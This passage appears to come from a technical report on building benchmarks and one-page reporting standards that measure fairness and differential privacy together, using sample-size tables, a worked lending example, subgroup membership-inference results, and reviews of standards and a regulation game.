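The organisers also have to check that each dataset has a gap worth studying. Han and colleagues did this over ten runs with different splits, and their results show that a dataset can suit one fairness measure and not another. They advise against using ACS Employment to study gaps between the sexes, where the statistical parity difference was only 0.6 points, but the same models scored 10.8 points on their equalized odds measure, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The organisers should therefore approve each dataset only for specific fairness measures.

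### How many people each group needs

The organisers should first decide on the smallest gap they want to detect. Suppose two groups have $n$ test records each, and the model is right about a share $p_A$ of one group and $p_B$ of the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, they need

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{d^2}.$$

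Detecting a 5-point accuracy gap between groups when accuracies are near 80% takes about 1,000 people per group. A joint benchmark also has to detect whether privacy changes that gap, which requires comparing two models, and whether privacy changes the effect of a fairness intervention, which requires four.

| Smallest difference to detect | Gap in one model | Change in the gap between two models | Change in an intervention's effect |
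|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 | 160 | 310 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 630 | 1,260 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 3,900 | 7,850 |

(The last two columns assume that 10% of people switch between a right and a wrong prediction when privacy is added. The last also assumes that the switches with and without the intervention are unrelated.)

The equal opportunity difference depends only on people with the positive outcome. In the first bank example, 20% of group B would repay, so including 1,000 repayers would require 5,000 people from that group.

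The popular datasets are too small for this. Setting aside a fifth of Adult for testing, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark does, gives a test set with about 3,100 women, of whom about 350 have high incomes. With a model that finds 60% of high earners, a single split can reliably detect only equal opportunity differences of about 8 points or more. The benchmark's version of COMPAS, with about 1,000 test defendants, has roughly the same limit for the accuracy gap. Repeating the test on 20 splits helps less than it seems to, because the splits reuse the same people.

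### Artificial data with a known bias

Artificial records avoid the shortage of people, and their makers know exactly how unfair the data are. Angelozzi and Arcolezi generated such records with six settings covering imbalance between groups, historical bias and measurement bias. They did this partly to isolate each source of bias, for example by biasing only the outcome or only one input. However, they tuned the values to produce large gaps, and their main results use only one of the six settings.

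A shared benchmark should fix its settings before anyone trains a model, and vary one cause of unfairness at a time. The evidence on private training suggests at least three: a group's share of the data, how hard its outcomes are to predict, and how many records there are of each type of person. One setting should contain no bias. Any gap measured there is due to chance or the training method, so this setting can reveal methods that create unfairness.

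Since the organisers know the rule that generates the records, they can generate test records for 100,000 people in each group. They can also score predictions against both the unbiased outcomes and the biased ones that the model learned from. They can't learn from artificial data how common each kind of bias is in real lending, so the benchmark needs real datasets too.

### Rules for running it

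Entrants should submit training code instead of finished models. The privacy budget belongs to the training procedure, and a strong attack requires the organisers to retrain the model many times and to know which records went into each version. They would run every entry under the same rules:

- **Four arms.** They test every intervention with and without privacy, next to models with no intervention. They also include a model that always gives the commoner prediction, since some private models do no better.
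- **Equal tuning.** Each arm tries settings at random. The number of tries is random too, as Papernot and Steinke's upper bounds on the privacy loss require, and comes from the same distribution for every arm. The organisers publish the budget with and without tuning. Angelozzi and Arcolezi mostly kept default settings, which treats methods alike but doesn't show what a well-tuned private model can do.
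- **Several budgets.** Five values, such as 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3 and 8, would be enough to see a gap widen as privacy tightens and then close when the model stops working. The value of $\delta$, the protected unit and the definition of neighbouring datasets stay the same throughout.
- **All runs counted.** Failed runs stay in the results, and every average has an interval. Angelozzi and Arcolezi left some intervals out of their plots because they were so wide that they dominated the picture, but a bank choosing a method needs to see exactly those.

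The computing time is manageable. Five privacy budgets give 12 versions of each intervention, two without privacy and ten with it. With 20 splits and an average of 20 settings, each intervention needs 4,800 training runs per dataset. Han and colleagues' 45,079 runs took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes each, so 4,800 similar runs would take about 1,500 GPU hours. Half of these runs use no intervention, so they need to be done only once per dataset. The attacks would add more computing time because they need their own comparison models.

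### Attacks on each subgroup

Suleymanov and colleagues provide a good basis for a benchmark. They measure a subgroup's privacy risk by the attack's balanced accuracy on that subgroup, and the disparity by the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup accuracies. They want auditors to treat this disparity as another dimension of fairness and report it with the usual fairness gaps.

However, the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup scores is biased upwards, as is the largest fairness gap among many groups. If an attack guesses at random and each of four subgroups has 25 members of the training data and 25 non-members, chance alone would produce a difference of about 15 points on average. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 2 points. Suleymanov and colleagues averaged their results over 20 runs to deal with small samples. This reduces the bias only if researchers average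 each subgroup's score across runs before subtracting. If they average the differences from each run instead, the bias remains.

The organisers should also choose the attack's thresholds on separate records, and repeat the attack with membership assigned at random, as Askari and Golnari did.

### A one-page report

A reporting standard has to work for organisations that will never enter a benchmark, such as a bank. Much of what the standard needs already exists. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed short documents to accompany published models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists what organisations should document about an AI system, and NIST's separate privacy guidelines cover how to state a privacy guarantee.

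The lending model and all the figures in the report below are invented. "Existing" marks items that appear in earlier proposals, and "evidence" marks items that the conflicting results on private training show to be necessary.

| Item | Invented lending model | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decides on personal loans | Existing |
| Data | 60,000 past borrowers for training, 12,000 for testing | Existing |
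| People missing | Refused applicants, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid | Existing |
| Positive prediction | Approval | Evidence |
| Protected unit | One borrower, with all their loans | Existing |
| Neighbouring datasets | One borrower added or removed | Existing |
| Privacy budget | $\varepsilon=3$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ ($\mu=0.72$) | Existing |
| Budget with tuning | About 18, for 20 training runs | Evidence |
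| Real records outside the budget | 2,000 borrowers, used to set the approval threshold | Evidence |
| Attack | LiRA with 256 comparison models; the attacker sees scores and knows the training settings | Existing |
| Fairness intervention | None | Evidence |
| Group labels | Stated by borrowers on a form; only the compliance team has access; the model doesn't use them | Evidence |

The budget with tuning is calculated on the Gaussian scale. Twenty runs with $\mu=0.72$ have a combined $\mu$ of $0.72\sqrt{20}\approx 3.2$, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 18 at the same $\delta$. Adding the $\varepsilon$ values of the 20 runs would give 60.

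The second part of the report gives results for each subgroup, next to those of an ordinary model given the same tuning. Reporting accuracy by subgroup is an existing idea, and Suleymanov and colleagues propose reporting attack results the same way.

| Subgroup | Test records | Correct, private | Correct, ordinary | Attack accuracy, private | Attack accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 7,200 | 90.0% ± 0.7 | 91.0% | 50.6% ± 0.8 | 52.5% |
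| A, defaulted | 1,800 | 60.0% ± 2.3 | 62.0% | 51.9% ± 1.6 | 55.0% |
| B, repaid | 2,100 | 84.0% ± 1.6 | 88.0% | 52.3% ± 1.5 | 55.5% |
| B, defaulted | 900 | 62.0% ± 3.2 | 62.7% | 55.0% ± 2.3 | 63.0% |

The last part gives overall figures and gaps. It also includes a second baseline that approves everyone, because of the evidence on models that learn nothing.

| Measure | Private model | Ordinary model | Approve everyone |
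|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| Statistical parity difference | 9.8 ± 1.8 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 6.0 ± 1.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | 2.0 ± 3.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attack accuracy, everyone | 51.4% | 54.2% | 50% |

Private training lowered the approval rate among repayers by 4 points in group B and 1 point in group A, so the equal opportunity difference doubled. If the private and non-private models gave different decisions for 8% of repayers in each group, the margin of error on that 3-point increase is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

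Reporting only the overall attack accuracy of 51.4% would have hidden the 55.0% accuracy for defaulters in group B. A better attack could exceed both figures and do more harm, because the privacy guarantee limits accuracy only to about 64%. The intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of test records. To make a claim about the training method rather than this one model, a researcher would also have to include the variation across repeated training runs.

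### What existing standards ask for

Model cards already break down a model's results by group and by combinations of groups, but the original template has no entry for a privacy budget or a privacy attack. ISO and IEC have published two documents on bias, but neither is a privacy standard. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) covers bias in AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers how to treat unwanted bias in classification and regression.

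NIST's framework calls for assessing both fairness and privacy on the same system. Its "Measure" heading covers examining and documenting privacy risk (2.10), and evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results (2.11). The framework also supports other parts of the one-page report, since it calls for documented test sets, measures of uncertainty, comparisons with benchmarks, and a record of any risks the organisation can't measure.

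The framework is weak because it is voluntary and names no measure of fairness or privacy. A bank could arguably satisfy both lines with a fairness test of this year's model and a privacy review of last year's. It could also report a privacy risk for borrowers as a whole without checking whether one group bears most of it.

The line on measuring fairness in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may change. According to a notice on the framework, a revised version is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, which appear in the framework's guidance on who should make decisions about AI risks. The line on measuring fairness uses "fairness and bias" instead, so it could stay the same.

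More recent official work tends to cover either fairness or privacy, but not both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include privacy breaches but not fairness. A shared vocabulary like this would help with the attack line in the report, because papers now describe similar attackers in different terms.

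The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has a framework that examiners can use to assess advanced AI, including in credit decisions. It has separate parts on privacy, compliance, testing and documentation. No part is named after fairness, though fair-lending law would presumably come under compliance. An examiner who follows such a structure could check a model's privacy and its treatment of applicants without comparing the two.

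### Fairness depends on context

Critics can object that no standard should settle which fairness measure matters. A lender may care most about a gap in approval rates, while a hospital may care more about missed diagnoses. A benchmark that ranked methods by one measure would push researchers towards methods that score well on that measure, whatever the application.

The subgroup table addresses much of this objection. A reader can calculate the accuracy gap, the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference and equalized odds from each subgroup's size and share of correct predictions, so the bank doesn't have to choose one measure for the reader. A benchmark can likewise publish one ranking per measure. The table doesn't help with individual fairness or with groups that the bank never recorded, and no standard format can show whether past defaults were themselves the result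 of unfair loan terms.

### Over-fitting to the benchmark

Once a benchmark is fixed, people design methods to do well on it, which can happen without any bad intent. If 100 teams submit equally good methods and the measured gap has a standard error of 1 point, the best entry will appear about 2.5 points fairer than average by luck.

If entrants submit code, the organisers can keep some test records hidden and limit how often each team may submit. They can also generate new artificial data every year from the same rules and compare the old ranking with the new one. Real data are harder to refresh, although census surveys come out annually and cover every US state.

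### Old datasets

Adult and COMPAS are poor stand-ins for real decisions. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) criticise the Adult task of predicting whether someone earns more than \$50,000, because the threshold is arbitrary and the measured unfairness depends on it. About 31% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women earn that much, so a perfect predictor would have a statistical parity difference of about 20 points. With a much higher threshold, hardly anyone would qualify and the difference would shrink towards zero. The outcome recorded in COMPAS is rearrest, which depends on where the police make arrests as well as on who commits crimes.

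Ding and colleagues built new tasks from US census surveys to replace Adult. These tasks are larger, and researchers can change the threshold, the state and the year. But newer data don't guarantee a better test. Han and colleagues examined five of these tasks and judged three unsuitable for studying fairness by either sex or race, though they did recommend Adult.

A reasonable compromise is to keep Adult for comparison with earlier results and base the rankings on larger datasets. None of these datasets contains lending decisions, so a high ranking is only a reason to try a method, and the bank still has to report results for its own applicants.

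### Exposing people by reporting on them

Results for small groups can reveal things about the people in them. Suppose a bank reports that its model refused loans to all four defaulters in a village and to none of the people who repaid. Anyone who knows that a neighbour was in the test data and was refused by the model can infer that the neighbour defaulted. Comparing reports published before and after one person left the data can also reveal information about that person.

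Adding noise to the published counts solves this and barely changes the results for large groups. The subgroup table contains eight counts (right and wrong predictions for each of four subgroups), and each person is included in only one count. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to each count therefore gives every test borrower differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$. The noise would typically change the accuracy figure for a group of 900 people by less than 0.2 percentage points. It could easily change the figure for a subgroup of 20 by 5 points or more, but sampling error already makes that figure nearly useless. The bank should merge such small groups or leave them out, and say which it did.

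Attack figures are harder to publish safely because auditors calculate them from the training records, and the model's own privacy budget doesn't cover their release. Adding simple noise may not be enough, because LiRA trains comparison models on some of the same records, so one borrower's record can affect the attack's guesses about others. The safest course is to round the attack figures, publish them only for large subgroups, and show the details to an auditor in confidence.

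### Who should choose the balance

Even a perfect benchmark can't determine which model a bank should use. Its results give a Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, and the bank still has to choose among them.

Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, treat this as a game between three players. A fairness regulator sets the largest acceptable gap, $\gamma$, and a privacy regulator sets the largest acceptable budget, $\varepsilon$. A builder, who mainly wants accuracy, then trains a model with a gap of $\hat\gamma$ and a budget of $\hat\varepsilon$. The players take turns, and the regulators can fine the builder in proportion to any excess. The builder tries to minimise

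$$\text{error}+\lambda_p C_p\max(0,\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)+\lambda_f C_f\max(0,\hat\gamma-\gamma),$$

where $C_p$ and $C_f$ are the rates of the fines and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$ convert them into the builder's terms. In the simulations, $\lambda_p$ was 0.01. With $C_p=1$, exceeding the privacy limit by 4 would hurt the builder as much as losing 4 points of accuracy. If the breach gained 5 points, the builder would simply pay. With $C_p=1.5$, the fine would be worth 6 points, and the builder would comply. A fine that is far too high might drive the builder out of the market altogether.

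Yaghini and colleagues simulated the game mostly with models that classify faces. Without fines, all four test games ended with the builder breaking either the fairness or the privacy limit. When the builder moved first instead of the regulators, its models, which can decline to answer, were on average 5 points more accurate and answered 5 points more of the queries. The gap between groups grew by only 2 points, but the privacy budget rose by 4. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should announce their limits before companies build.

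To set sensible limits, the regulators need to know the frontier, which they estimate in the game by training models on their own data. In one simulation, the regulators and the builder used different collections of faces, and the game still settled in much the same way. A shared benchmark could supply these estimates, but only for tasks similar to its own. Yaghini and colleagues found that frontiers differ between tasks, and they warn that limits based on classifying age might be ineffective or too strict for classifying gender. Limits derived from the Adult dataset would be even less reliable for a bank's loans.

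The game also takes the regulators' goals as given. It can show how to enforce a limit of $\varepsilon=3$, but not whether 3 is the right limit. The borrowers whose data and loans are at stake aren't players. Under NIST's framework, by contrast, organisations should consult affected communities where necessary. Public authorities could set limits after such consultation, and the bank could then choose among the models that meet those limits and publish the alternatives it rejected.

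The two regulators would have to work together. In another simulation, both fines started too low, and many games ended with gaps above the limit. Tripling both rates ended the fairness breaches but made the privacy breaches larger, and these did not all stop until the privacy regulator raised its rate again. A privacy regulator who saw only privacy reports could not have known that the stricter fairness fine might be part of the cause.
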